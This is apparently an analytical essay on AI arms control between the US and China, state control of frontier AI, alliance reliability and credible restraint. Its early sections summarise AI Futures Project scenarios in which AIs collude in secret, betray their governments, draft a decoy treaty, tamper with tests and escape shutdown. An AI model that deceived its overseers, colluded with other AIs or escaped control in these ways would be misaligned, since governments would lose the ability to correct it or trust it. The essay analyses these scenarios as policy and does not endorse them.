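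The American lead grows. In February 2028 OpenBrain's AI tells the President that he can hold back, race or make a deal, and he chooses to race, even in what is meant to be the more hopeful ending. The countries meet again in June, when American diplomats claim that China's new AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. This is the transparency-security trade-off again, since the weights would reveal everything DeepCent-2 could do. The Americans then suggest tests that China could run itself. The results are reassuring, but DeepCent-2 has been running security at the data centres and may have tampered with them.

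### Who drafts the agreement, and whom does it bind?

A deal finally comes in July 2028, when DeepCent-2 secretly contacts the American AI, Safer-4. It admits that it cares nothing for China and offers to betray the country. The two AIs divide the resources of outer space between them according to their power. They also draft a "decoy" treaty for the public, which promises peace and gives both countries most of what they want. A new AI will enforce both agreements, on chips that can run nothing else. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells its own government only about the decoy.

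In both endings, AIs draft the agreement and the governments' monitors mainly check that each country has replaced its chips. Neither government knows what it has agreed to in the race ending. In the slowdown ending, which is the hopeful one, only the American government knows, and around 2030 China's AI systems help to overthrow the Chinese government. A Chinese official who read that ending would have good reason never to sign an agreement that an American AI had helped to write.

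The slowdown treaty in this story binds its parties more tightly than any real one. New START let either party leave with three months' notice, whereas the AI enforcing this treaty follows it over any later order. The countries replace their chips gradually and at the same pace, so neither can gain by backing out halfway.

The AI Futures Project gives the example of a country that breaks the treaty after 30 per cent of the chips have been replaced. That country has to contend with the new chips on its own soil as well as all of its rival's chips. If the two countries started with equal numbers, it has 70 chips on its side for every 130 against it. Cheating becomes less attractive with each chip they replace, so neither country needs to trust the other.

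The method works less well when one country is far ahead. Suppose the leader has *k* times as many chips as its rival, and each country has replaced a share *r* of its chips. If the leader cheats, it keeps *k*(1 − *r*) chips and faces 1 + *kr*. The two amounts are equal when *r* = (*k* − 1)/2*k*.

| Leader's advantage in chips | Share replaced before cheating leaves the leader outnumbered |
|---|---|
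| None | 0% |
| 2 to 1 | 25% |
| 5 to 1 | 40% |
| 10 to 1 | 45% |

With OpenBrain's fivefold advantage after the takeover, China would be vulnerable until 40 per cent of the chips were new, because until then the United States could back out and still outnumber everything opposed to it. Counting chips is a crude way to measure military power, and it leaves out China's nuclear weapons. But the calculation supports bargaining early, because the weaker party has to accept the risk for longer as the gap grows.

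The AI Futures Project does not recommend the slowdown ending. It wrote the race ending first because it found that ending more plausible, then considered the most likely way people could have stayed in control. So the agreement in the slowdown ending is only a guess at what success might look like after a bad start.

### An agreement that comes after an attack

An agreement reached late can still have substance. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on the same story, three American companies are only a month apart. Agent-4 is misaligned again, but this time it escapes before anyone can shut it down. It offers to help dozens of governments, and more than a dozen start using it. The President orders most of OpenBrain's compute to be sold to a competitor whose AI looks more trustworthy. In December 2027 Iranian drones strike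 one of the competitor's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response.

By the end of that month the United States, China and a few other countries have signed a treaty. It results from another secret bargain between AIs, and again only the American government learns of the bargain. Under the treaty's public terms, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can use those chips for training. Inspectors from several countries stay on site with the machines, while intelligence agencies try to keep hidden compute below 5 per cent of the total.

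This agreement clearly has real effects, and the economy suffers so badly that some people want to abandon the agreement. The governments have to use such blunt methods because better ones aren't ready. As the year goes on, they fit servers with devices that show whether anyone is training a model, and the data centres gradually reopen. By the end of 2028 a speed limit on AI development has replaced the ban. If the devices had existed a year earlier, the same treaty would have done much less economic damage. So even someone who expects no treaty until after a disaster has a reason to work on verification.

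In a comment published with the scenario, Kokotajlo calls this sequence "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he says similar things happen quite often in his group's exercises. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or there might have been a world war. Players in those exercises know they are in a game about AI, so they may agree to grand treaties more readily than real presidents would.

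### A managed transition without a takeover

In *AI 2040*, the same group, the AI Futures Project, recommends "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two governments strike a verified deal that bans runaway AI research and spend a cautious decade making AI safe. Even under this plan, the economy would roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work.

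In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, one of the group's researchers, says the aim is to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Under the deal, several companies in several countries would keep developing AI. Plan A therefore comes closer to bargaining before anyone is too far ahead than either ending of *AI 2027* does, and it doesn't require a government to merge its companies into one project.

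In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that verification doesn't settle who keeps the lead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks Washington would be least likely to accept these concessions. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would be hard for Beijing to accept, because Beijing would see it as containment.

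Friedman is probably right about a leader that is confident of staying ahead, like the President in the race ending, but he is less persuasive about one that doubts its position. If spies can steal a model within months, or if the leader fears what its next model might do, its lead is worth less and it may be willing to give some of it up. But a government can usually find advisers who will tell it that its lead is safe.

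Both paths also assume that somebody will pull ahead quickly, which may not happen. In one of the scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, investors lose enthusiasm and stop funding enormous data centres, and AI spreads slowly because each use needs customising and security checks. Governments would then have far more time to negotiate, though probably less interest in doing so.

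The other stories all come from the AI Futures Project, and the three dramatic agreements share an unusual idea about AIs designing their own enforcer, so the stories should not be treated as independent evidence. They are most useful for showing problems that an orderly plan would have to solve, such as China's alarm at the American takeover.

### How far has state control gone?

Governments have much less control over frontier AI in late 2026 than they do in these stories. Most of that control lies on a scale from buying AI, through regulating it, to operating it directly.

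The US government is still mainly a customer of AI companies. The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI let officers decide when to use a model, but the companies decide how to build it and sell much the same product to others. A dispute in early 2026 tested how much control this gives the government. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act, the same law as in the stories. He also threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, which would push defence contractors to stop using its models in their military work.

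In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

A customer can take its money elsewhere, as the Pentagon did, without gaining control of the supplier. The two threats also contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use and the other that it was too important to do without. The dispute matters for arms control because Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons was a real limit on military AI set by a company. China could not have relied on that limit, since the American government was trying to remove it and had other suppliers.

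The White House accord of September 2026 goes slightly further than purchase. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that leading AI companies agreed to let "independent auditors" assess whether their systems work as the designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their AI from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. These promises are voluntary, and the accord gives the government no power to close a data centre or seize a model if a company breaks one. The accord might still help a future treaty a little, because auditors who learn to examine frontier models for an American president could later do the same for a treaty.

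On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate, although its name suggests something like OpenBrain's oversight committee. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations and AI companies among the groups the force will approach. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* lists the other three leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office.

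STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play. If the 120 days began with the announcement, its report is due in early February 2027. The force will also look at how companies report AI hacks and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. This work could be useful for the AI incident channel with China.

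The term "super intelligence" adds to the confusion. An executive order of 29 September, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". For now the new term has the old legal definition, as Gulf News explains, so it covers a lot of ordinary software, but a foreign analyst could easily miss this. A "Super Intelligence Force" whose leaders include the country's top intelligence official and a senior Pentagon official sounds like a state weapons programme, even if it has no laboratory. Clayton has also said that "the risk of not being first is high", which won't reassure Beijing.

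The US government is working more closely with companies on security too. Fudan University describes a White House memorandum that accuses actors, mainly Chinese ones, of copying American models by distillation (training a model on another model's answers). The memorandum calls for agencies and companies to share intelligence and coordinate their defences. This is a much looser arrangement than in *AI 2027*, where soldiers and spies join OpenBrain's security team at about this stage.

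China regulates its companies more tightly. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and a 2017 law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work. But there is no public sign of a merger like the one in *AI 2027*, and several Chinese companies still compete to build the best models.

Authority over AI in China is also scattered. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight official bodies with a stake in AI, including the armed forces, and finds that none has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes CnAISDA, China's AI safety body, as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government, though some take it to be the body that evaluates those risks. Its leaders say they have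 official support, which Carnegie finds credible, but its exact relationship to the government is unclear.

| Arrangement in late 2026 | What it gives the government | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts | Access to models on negotiated terms | Purchase |
| White House accord | Promises it can't enforce | Between purchase and regulation |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordination and advice | Short of regulation, though its report could lead there |
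| China's rules for public chatbots | Power to review them before release | Regulation |
| China's intelligence law | A legal claim on companies' help | Between regulation and state operation |
| Military research laboratories in both countries | AI that the state develops itself | State operation, but apparently not of frontier models |

The last row is somewhat uncertain, because armed forces don't publish everything they build and China or the United States could have a secret frontier project. Such a project would need a very large data centre and many researchers, though, and somebody would probably notice their absence from the companies.

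### Does state control make a treaty easier?

A treaty binds states, so a government that agrees to limit AI must be able to make its companies comply. Nuclear limits were simple to carry out because the American government owned all of the country's warheads and could meet New START's limits by giving orders to its own forces. A president who promised China a cap on training runs today would probably need a new law, and AI companies would lobby against it and perhaps sue.

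Asia Society argues that China and the United States both need institutions that can define dangerous capabilities, test for them and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. It doubts that this will produce a single arms control treaty, and expects one or two years of work on a looser set of expert channels and political oversight. China's eight bodies would find it hard to give the other side's negotiators one reliable answer, as would a four-man task force in Washington that has yet to decide what the government's role should be.

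State control could also keep models from being stolen. Theft matters more for AI than for missiles because a government that steals a model's weights has a working copy, whereas it would still need a factory to build a missile from stolen plans. If Boral can steal whatever Arden builds, a promise by Boral not to train a powerful model does little to restrain it. In *AI 2027*, thefts of models stop only after both governments impose military-grade security. One supervised project in each country would also be easier to inspect than a dozen.

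The same security makes a country harder for outsiders to monitor. In the story, OpenBrain's staff must obtain security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires AI safety sympathisers because they might talk to the press. Yet the public, Congress and foreign governments learn about Agent-4 from a leak to the press. A state programme could close off most of the open sources from which China now learns about American AI, and China would then have to demand intrusive inspections instead. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone creates them, and a government that regarded AI as a comparable weapon might well do the same for AI.

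State control also tends to mix civilian and military work. If the army and hospitals use the same data centres, an inspector who checks one will learn about the other. This mixing could push AI further into the "dead zone" where Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements.

A government can keep civilian and military work apart if it plans to. In 2006 India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear reactors from its military ones, and it opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to international inspectors while keeping the rest closed. Dividing data centres the same way would let inspectors into the civilian ones without showing them any military work. But unlike a reactor, a model could be copied from an inspected data centre to a closed one in an afternoon, so the division would protect secrets better than it would enforce limits.

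The most serious objection is that rivals may see a takeover as preparation for an attack, whether or not it is. Debs and Monteiro showed why a state might strike at a programme that it expected to shift the balance of power. A government suddenly gathering half the world's AI compute would look very much like such a programme. Concentrating the compute in a few places also gives an attacker better targets. In the story, more than half of DeepCent's compute ends up in one guarded zone, which makes it easier for the Pentagon to plan a strike.

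Some of the people in charge may not want a treaty either. The summary of *AI 2027* points out that the executives and defence officials who decide whether to slow down would lose a lot of power by doing so. Private companies also have a reason to resist a slowdown, since it costs them money, but unlike governments they cannot classify the evidence against them. In the slowdown ending, a presidential candidate complains that an unelected committee controls the most powerful technology in the world, and the Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow.

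A treaty seems to need much less state control than there is in either ending of *AI 2027*. To comply, a government must be able to license large training runs, admit inspectors, enforce security and shut down a project that breaks the rules. Strong regulation can do all of this without giving one project everyone else's chips. Companies will look for loopholes, and officials may lack the expertise to find them. But regulation would alarm a rival less, and most of it would be worth having even if no treaty followed.

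If a government decided to run frontier AI itself, the order of its steps would matter a great deal. It could offer inspections first, then pool its chips in stages that its rival could match. In the slowdown ending, the President instead secures his fivefold advantage in November and leaves diplomats to discuss a treaty in December, when his own side already expects to do better without one. A managed transition can unintentionally become a breakdown in this way.

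| | Breakdown | Managed transition |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | One state gains a large lead, or its rivals believe it has | A government acts before anyone is far ahead |
| **Controller** | Companies at first, then governments acting in haste | Governments, through strong regulation or direct operation |
| **Verification** | Spying, then crude measures such as switching off most chips | Inspections and devices on chips, if they are ready in time |
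| **Incentive to defect** | Strong for a state losing ground, while the leader sees little reason to sign anything | Weaker while the sides are level, but stronger if one side pools its compute first |
| **Typical failure** | Sabotage or war, or an agreement that hides continued competition | Rivals see the takeover as a bid for dominance, and talks collapse |

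## Do alliances survive when one member pulls far ahead?

A government that took charge of its country's AI might alarm its allies as well as its rivals. The United States has promised to help defend about thirty NATO members and several countries in Asia and the Pacific, and those countries have planned their own forces around that promise. If AI made the United States much stronger, its allies would have to ask whether it still needed them and whether they could still refuse its demands.

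Inspectors can sometimes check that rivals are refraining from what an arms control treaty prohibits, but an alliance requires its members to act, usually in a war that hasn't started, so nobody can verify the promise until it is too late to make other arrangements. Legal exits also matter less in an alliance. A country must give a year's notice to leave NATO, but it can let an ally down without leaving, because the treaty obliges each member only to take "such action as it deems necessary" when someone attacks another.

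### Abandonment and entrapment

Members of an alliance have two opposite fears, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder calls abandonment and entrapment in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). Abandonment means that an ally leaves the alliance, breaks an explicit promise or fails to give expected support. Entrapment means that an ally drags a state into a war over interests the state doesn't share.

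The usual example of entrapment is 1914. Martin Murphy, writing for the Heritage Foundation, describes how German encouragement made Austria-Hungary feel safe enough to make humiliating demands of Serbia, even though Russia backed Serbia. The example is imperfect because, as Snyder notes, some historians think Germany wanted the war, in which case Austria-Hungary hardly trapped it.

Reducing one of these fears tends to increase the other. A firm promise of support reassures an ally but may also make it reckless. A vague promise gives a state more control over its ally, but the ally may look for protection elsewhere, and an enemy may conclude that nobody will come to the ally's aid. Conciliating the enemy may also drive the ally away. Before 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, understood that Britain's ties with France and Russia frightened Germany, but he feared losing both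 partners if he tried to reassure it.

Snyder thought this dilemma was milder in the Cold War, when the West Europeans had no realistic alternative to the United States. He believed this was a major reason NATO's quarrels lasted so long, since members could disagree with little risk of breaking up the alliance. If the United States and China now pulled far ahead of everyone else in AI, American allies might again complain loudly but stay in their alliances.

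But the Cold War alliance also depended on what the United States needed. Snyder argues that a stronger ally depends on its partners indirectly. The United States didn't need Belgium's help to defend its own territory, but it wanted to keep the Soviet Union from controlling Western Europe. An AI lead could weaken that motive, because a government that no longer feared its rival would care less about which countries the rival dominated.

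### What happened to 304 alliances

Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that states fulfilled their alliance commitments about 75 per cent of the time. This figure may understate how dependable alliances are, because an enemy is more likely to attack a country whose allies seem unlikely to help, so the firmest commitments may never be tested in war.

In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) followed 304 two-country alliances formed between 1816 and 1989, in peace as well as in war, to see how they ended. In 105 of them, or about a third, a member violated a major provision or pulled out early. The members replaced another 75 with agreements that carried different obligations. In total, governments chose to end 180 of the alliances early, or 59 per cent. Of the rest, 47 ran their full term, 33 ended when a member lost its independence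 to an outside power, and 44 were either still in force in 2001 or had been replaced by new agreements with the same obligations.

Leeds and Savun measured power with an index of each state's share of the world's total capabilities. They counted a change as significant if either member's share had risen or fallen by more than 10 per cent since the alliance began. A rise from 5 per cent of world power to 5.6 per cent would count. After such a change, the risk that the alliance would end early at any given time was 88 per cent higher.

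Their separate estimates for violation and renegotiation are more revealing. Some of the percentages below are converted from their published coefficients.

| Feature of the alliance | Risk of violation | Chance of renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| A member's power has changed by more than 10 per cent | 154% higher | No clear effect |
| A member's political institutions have changed | 76% higher | No clear effect |
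| It joins a major power and a minor one | 59% lower | 46% lower |
| It includes cooperation outside defence | 62% lower | No clear effect |
| It has a fixed term or terms for ending it | No clear effect | 168% higher |

Changes in power were thus followed much more clearly by broken promises than by new bargains. This suggests that allies may not adjust their terms calmly as AI changes what each contributes. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the gap between the two effects could be due to chance. In the published version, *Terminating Alliances*, Leeds and Savun also conclude that changes in power make opportunistic violations more likely.

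In the model, alliances that were unequal from the start are less likely to end in violation than equal ones. A great power that protects a small country often gets something else in return, such as a base or diplomatic support, and may still want that after the military balance shifts. A power change multiplies the risk of violation by about 2.54 and an unequal start multiplies it by 0.41, so together they nearly cancel, at 1.04. An unequal alliance whose balance has shifted is therefore about as likely to end in violation as an equal one whose balance hasn't.

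America's alliances support the more hopeful view that alliances can survive a large gap in power. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad, cites figures from the political scientist Brian Blankenship showing that American alliances made since the Second World War have lasted more than 40 years on average, compared with less than ten for alliances among other states between 1815 and 1944. The United States was far stronger than nearly all its allies throughout. But the earlier period included two world wars, which destroyed many alliances along with the states that had made them.

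### Slow shifts and fast ones

An AI lead might not show up in the index, whose six components include steel production, energy use and the number of soldiers. A country could gain a large advantage in cyber attack without producing more steel.

The study also does not account for speed, so a 12 per cent change over twenty years counts the same as one over a single year. James Morrow, whose work on the laws of war came up earlier, had tested power changes within five-year periods and also found that they made alliances more likely to end, but five years is a long time in AI. Leeds and Savun also left out alliances with more than two members, so their results cover America's treaty with Japan but not NATO.

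Large changes in power seem to strain alliances, since the finding held when Leeds and Savun tried thresholds from 5 to 30 per cent. We can't tell from it what a shift lasting eighteen months would do. A fast shift might do more damage because allies would have no time to change their forces or budgets. It might also leave an alliance formally intact, because governments took nine years on average to end one and would barely have begun debating it after eighteen months.

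### Would the leader still come?

Extended deterrence is one state's promise to defend another, including with nuclear weapons. The promise has always been hard to believe. In 1961 President de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris, and no American president has had a fully convincing answer.

If James Fearon is right, even a country with an AI lead would remain open to nuclear attack. But it could perhaps protect its allies better against conventional attack, using drones and sensors to stop an invasion at the border. That would help a good deal, because the leader would less often face the choice de Gaulle described, between risking its own cities and abandoning an ally.

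Suppose Fearon is wrong, and AI lets the leader limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war. Its promises might then become more believable. Arden has a small ally, Corin, on Boral's border, and keeping Corin independent is worth 5 to Arden. Defending Corin carries a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear war in which Arden would lose 200, so the expected loss is 10 and Boral has good reason to doubt that Arden would fight. If better missile defences and submarine tracking cut Arden's losses in such a war to 80, the expected loss falls to 4 and defending Corin is worth the risk.

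| Arden's situation | Value of Corin | Risk of nuclear war | Loss in that war | Expected cost | Is defending Corin worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI lead | 5 | 5% | 200 | 10 | No |
| AI limits the damage | 5 | 5% | 80 | 4 | Yes |
| Arden also needs Corin less | 3 | 5% | 80 | 4 | No |
| Boral also becomes quicker to launch | 5 | 10% | 80 | 8 | No |

The third row should worry allies. If Arden's new weapons no longer depend on Corin's ports and radar sites, Arden may abandon Corin even though defending it has never been safer. In the last row, Arden still values Corin, but Boral keeps its missiles ready to launch at short notice because it fears a disarming strike. An AI lead could therefore strengthen or weaken extended deterrence, and Corin's government would have trouble telling which, since it can't see Arden's private estimates of these numbers.

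Such doubts can also damage arms control. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops from the country. The United States pressed it to stop, and South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975. Several American allies could build nuclear weapons but have refrained partly because they trust American protection. If an AI lead destroyed that trust, the NPT could lose members that had never worried about AI arms control.

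### Depending on the leader's models

Allies would also have to decide whether to run their armed forces on the leader's AI. Armed forces have long depended on foreign suppliers for aircraft parts and ammunition, but a country that loses its supplier can usually keep flying for months on its stockpiles. If it relies on a model running in an American data centre, the supplier can switch that model off immediately.

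The United States has used a similar form of dependence as leverage before. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week and resumed after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. Ukraine is not a treaty ally, but treaty allies could conclude that the United States might put the same pressure on them. They could also be hurt by disputes they had no part in. An allied army that had built its planning around Anthropic's models would have worried about the company's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, because the outcome might have changed what the company could supply or on what terms.

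A leader has its own reasons to restrict access. Each ally that holds a copy of a model's weights gives spies another place to steal them. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let 18 close partners buy advanced AI chips freely but capped sales to most other countries, including Poland and several other NATO members. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. Until then, some NATO governments had reason to think that Washington didn't trust them with its chips, even though it would defend them in a war.

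Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs, and Britain expected the cooperation to continue. A 1946 American law ended it and made weapon designs secret from the moment they were created. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 the United States changed the law and signed an agreement to share designs with Britain again. The restriction had cost Britain a lot of money, but the alliance survived, and the restriction ended once Britain had knowledge worth trading. The United States made no such agreement with France, which tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's integrated military command in 1966 but stayed in the alliance.

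Few allies could copy Britain's answer in AI. France set up an agency for military AI in 2024 and bought it a supercomputer for classified work, and a French company, Mistral, builds large models. But Ferguson regards Western Europe and Russia as the two clear losers of the new era. He blames Western Europe's outdated armed forces, limited drone production, weak position in AI, and quarrels over defence-industry cooperation. His judgement of Western Europe may be too harsh. An army doesn't need the world's best model to sort satellite images or plan its supplies. In a crisis, a somewhat older model that it controls could be more useful than a better one that somebody else can switch off.

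### Splitting the alliance early

A rival that expects the leading state to be much stronger in a few years has good reason to separate that state from its allies now. This is the commitment problem again, with the allies counted as part of the shifting power. The rival can threaten the allies, or offer them something that makes the leading state's protection seem less necessary.

In the early 1980s, before the United States deployed new missiles in Western Europe, the Soviet Union warned Europeans that the missiles would make them targets and encouraged the large protests against the deployment. It also demanded that any agreement count British and French nuclear weapons as well as American ones. It walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the first missiles arrived. NATO held together, and the INF Treaty that followed did not cover British and French weapons.

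Britain and France now face a version of that old demand. The Shenzhen declaration doesn't call for them to join the American, Russian and Chinese dialogue on nuclear risks, but ECFR notes that Russian officials have previously insisted that any multilateral arms control talks include both countries. Both have been reluctant to join talks outside the group of five nuclear powers, mainly because their arsenals are much smaller. They have announced increases, but China's projected arsenal would still be far larger than either of theirs.

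Staying out of arms control talks is also risky for Europeans, because the three largest powers could settle matters that affect Europe without them. ECFR thinks Europeans have good reason to fear that the United States will make concessions over Ukraine to get an arms control deal with Russia. European governments could see such concessions as a form of abandonment, because they expect American support against Russia even though Ukraine is not an ally.

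ECFR recommends that Britain and France take part in modest measures. They already give voluntary notice of missile and space launches under an international code of conduct, so a shared notification agreement would add little burden. New crisis centres would give them a secure line to Russia. Even a cap on missiles and launchers would barely constrain them, because of how their forces are built. Their participation might also help persuade China to join.

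China's proposal would be harder for American allies to accept. Its 2025 white paper on arms control proposes that all five powers pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. ECFR reports criticism that such a pledge would be unenforceable and possibly counterproductive. The pledge would also limit extended deterrence, because part of America's promise to its allies is that it might use nuclear weapons first to stop a conventional invasion. That part of the promise would matter more if AI gave China or Russia a conventional advantage over a neighbour.

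AI creates more ways to divide allies. China could offer US allies capable models to download and run themselves, which would ease their fear of losing access to American ones. China could also threaten their exports. Leeds and Savun found that the risk of an alliance ending early rose by 226 per cent when a member formed a new alliance outside it. They warn that this figure is probably misleading, since states often look for a new partner because they already want to leave the old one. A rival might therefore do better to target an ally that has begun to doubt the leader.

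### What the allies can withhold

The leader still needs things it doesn't have at home. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that sits beside them. When the United States restricted China's access to chip-making equipment in 2022, it needed Japan and the Netherlands to impose similar limits, and both did the following year.

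This leverage can work quickly. If an American company doubles its stock of AI chips every year, half the chips it plans to run a year from now don't exist yet. An ally that stopped supplying equipment or memory couldn't take back installed chips, but it could slow the leader's growth. The threat is awkward to use, though, because ASML's machines contain American parts and the allies want American chips themselves. The United States is also trying to move more chip production home.

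Geography may give weaker allies more lasting influence. American early-warning radars stand in England and Greenland, and a base at Pine Gap in Australia serves American intelligence satellites. AI for tracking submarines needs sensors, and the best places for them include waters off Norway, Iceland and Japan. Better AI could therefore make some allies' coasts more valuable.

Ferguson puts the most weight on data and factories. Ukraine reported more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025, and he thinks its data is the best in the world for training military AI. China has plenty of drones but hasn't fought a war since 1979. He also argues that drone factories in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could have given the United States reserve capacity in case China attacked Taiwan. In his view, poor coordination with Ukraine contributed to what he considers America's defeat in its war with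 Iran. That claim is hard to test, but a leading country that thought it no longer needed allies could easily make the same mistake.

Electricity gives allies less influence. Canada and Norway have plenty of hydropower, and the Gulf states can build power stations quickly, but the United States can also expand its own supply. Data centres abroad are harder to protect, and host countries may worry about being drawn into a conflict, since a rival trying to stop American AI could target those outside America first.

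Allies could write some of this mutual need into their agreements. In Leeds and Savun's data, alliances that covered trade, territory or other matters besides defence were much less likely to end in violation, and those that set terms for ending the alliance were more likely to end in renegotiation. Leeds and Savun acknowledge that this may be because friendlier states choose broader agreements, so copying the design might not bring the same results. An ally could still offer chip equipment and sensor sites in return for guaranteed access to models, with both sides reviewing the terms every two years. The ally would probably get better terms by asking now, while the leader still depends on foreign factories for its next generation of chips.

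## What could make a stronger state's promise of restraint believable?

Allies can withhold chip-making equipment from a country with an AI lead, but its rivals usually have less to withhold. Those rivals must either trust the leader or act before it becomes too strong to stop. Restraint is a stronger state's policy of not threatening its rivals' survival even when it could. A rival that believed the stronger state would keep to this policy would have much less reason to risk a preventive war.

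Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would show restraint. They present this as self-interest, because even a war the United States won would probably do it great harm. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep deterrence stable, even though this made it somewhat less able to win a nuclear war.

### Why today's promise may not last

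A promise is easier to believe if breaking it carries a large penalty, but a penalty that looks large today may be trivial after a big shift in power. Suppose Arden, with an economy of $3 trillion, deposits $90 billion abroad, or 3 per cent of a year's output, and agrees to forfeit the money if it attacks Boral. If AI makes Arden's economy ten times larger, the deposit will equal only 0.3 per cent of a year's output, while dominating Boral may be worth more than before. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

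They also describe a type shift problem, in which a state's intentions change. An election may replace a cautious president with a reckless one, or the same president may become more aggressive once dominance looks possible. Nobody in government has ever held that much power, so officials' past conduct is poor evidence of how they would use it. Arden therefore needs a commitment that would restrain even a worse government than its current one.

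### Putting a price on aggression

Patell and Guest adapt one of Fearon's models to compare kinds of commitment. In the model, one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival must decide whether to attack first. The stronger state may be restrained or aggressive, and the rival can't tell which.

The stronger state can make a promise that it would be harmed by breaking. A president might vow in public to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the vow would damage his standing with voters and foreign governments. In the model, this works only if the damage is at least as large as an aggressive state's gain from dominance. If dominance is worth 100 to Arden and the damage to its reputation would be 20, an aggressive Arden would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. If the damage were 120, even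 an aggressive Arden would keep its word. Boral still wouldn't learn which kind of Arden it faced, because both kinds have a reason to promise. The exception is an aggressive state so afraid of being overtaken that it would rather fight now than hold back later.

Damage to its reputation alone is unlikely to deter a stronger state from breaking its promise. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country gains from it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, and a dominant state would need their cooperation less.

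Sunk costs, which a state pays immediately whatever it does later, are even less useful. The usual example is mobilising troops, which shows willingness to fight. To show restraint, Arden might spend heavily on research into making AI follow rules, but Boral would suspect that Arden wanted the research anyway. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, are similar but fall due in the future. An aggressive state would gladly pay either kind to prevent an attack while it was still vulnerable, because it gains the most from surviving until it is dominant.

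A reducible cost is one that a state pays in advance and can recover later through its conduct. A government that builds bomb shelters, for example, recovers some of the expense through lower losses if it goes to war. To signal restraint, a state would need to pay a cost that it recovers by keeping the peace.

A stronger state could make its promise more believable by leaving something valuable with an independent third party, which it would lose if it attacked. But if the state gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can behave well until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could instead keep AI chips indefinitely in a country it doesn't control, and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. A dominant United States might take them back by force, though it would have to strike the host at the same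 moment as its main target.

A fast shift would also weaken this kind of escrow. If Arden keeps half of its chips abroad and then doubles its total stock within a year by adding chips at home, only a quarter will still be abroad. It would have to keep adding to the deposit even as its growing strength gave it less reason to. Patell and Guest briefly consider depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, but the risk of losing them probably wouldn't deter a government that was prepared to crush a nuclear power.

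### Removing the option to attack

The stronger state's intentions would matter much less if it could make itself unable to attack. Patell and Guest call such a commitment a foreclosure guarantee. For instance, the United States might build only AI systems that refuse to help design weapons for a disarming strike, even if the president asks.

Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably refuse military requests, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret system without the restriction. Even an AI that refused every military request might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help to build an unrestricted successor. Developers could try to make the restrictions persist through every later generation of AI, but that would make mistakes in them much harder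 to correct.

In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, which are weapons that can be used only for defence. A missile could carry a lock that disables it if it enters a rival's airspace. Similar locks already stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, although they restrain individuals and not the state itself.

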